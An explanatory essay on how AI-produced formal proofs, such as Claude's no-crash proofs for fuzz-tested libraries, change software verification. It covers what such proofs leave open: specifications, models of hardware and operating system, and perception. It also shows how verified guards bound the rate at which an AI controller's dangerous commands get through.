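A mathematical proof covers every case at once, which no amount of testing can do. Engineers have known how to prove things about programs for decades, but rarely did so because it took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with the verification company Theorem.

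The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into theorems, proving for 239 test programs that the code will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee applies within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Testing could never have established this guarantee, because even a ten-byte input can take more than a trillion trillion forms.

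The 1993 limits are no longer decisive for properties like these, because a proof that a failure can't happen removes the need for three billion hours of testing to show that it is rare. Most developers avoided proofs mainly because of their cost, which is falling fast. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) estimates that AI may have increased the amount of formally verified software a thousandfold.

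Keles is optimistic about the method but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" without saying which properties they have proved. A proof rests on definitions and on models of the processor and operating system, which humans have to check in some other way. When the proof is about compiled code, as in Anthropic and Theorem's work, it no longer depends on the compiler translating the program correctly, but it still depends on those definitions and models. A library that unpacks medical images could satisfy Anthropic's theorem and still return the wrong patient's scan.

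Much of the difficulty therefore moves to deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, describe specification and modelling as the new bottleneck. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) makes the same point about TLA+, a widely used language for checking designs. Engineers need to state a property before they can verify it. Making proofs easier to produce does little about wrong requirements, which have caused the most trouble in aviation.

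Perception is even harder to verify. An engineer can prove that the program running a neural network never crashes, but to prove that the network always recognises pedestrians, she would first have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers use neural networks for this task largely because they don't know how to write such a definition.

Proofs should help most with guards, because a guard's specification is short. A machine can check a property such as "Never change the dose by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute." Littlewood and Rushby worked out how to combine a guard with the system it protects without assuming that the two fail independently. Whether the guard contains a fault doesn't depend on what the AI is doing, so engineers can multiply the AI's failure rate by the probability that the guard contains any fault.

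Suppose an AI controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and engineers are 99% confident that its guard is free of faults. Leaving aside broken hardware, a dangerous command then gets through at most once in 100,000 hours. If a proof raised their confidence to 99.9%, the limit would be once in a million hours. To reach once in a billion hours, they would have to be 99.9999% confident in the guard, including the statement of what it should prevent. An AI can prove that the code matches that statement, but a doctor still has to decide whether the 0.75 in it is the right number.
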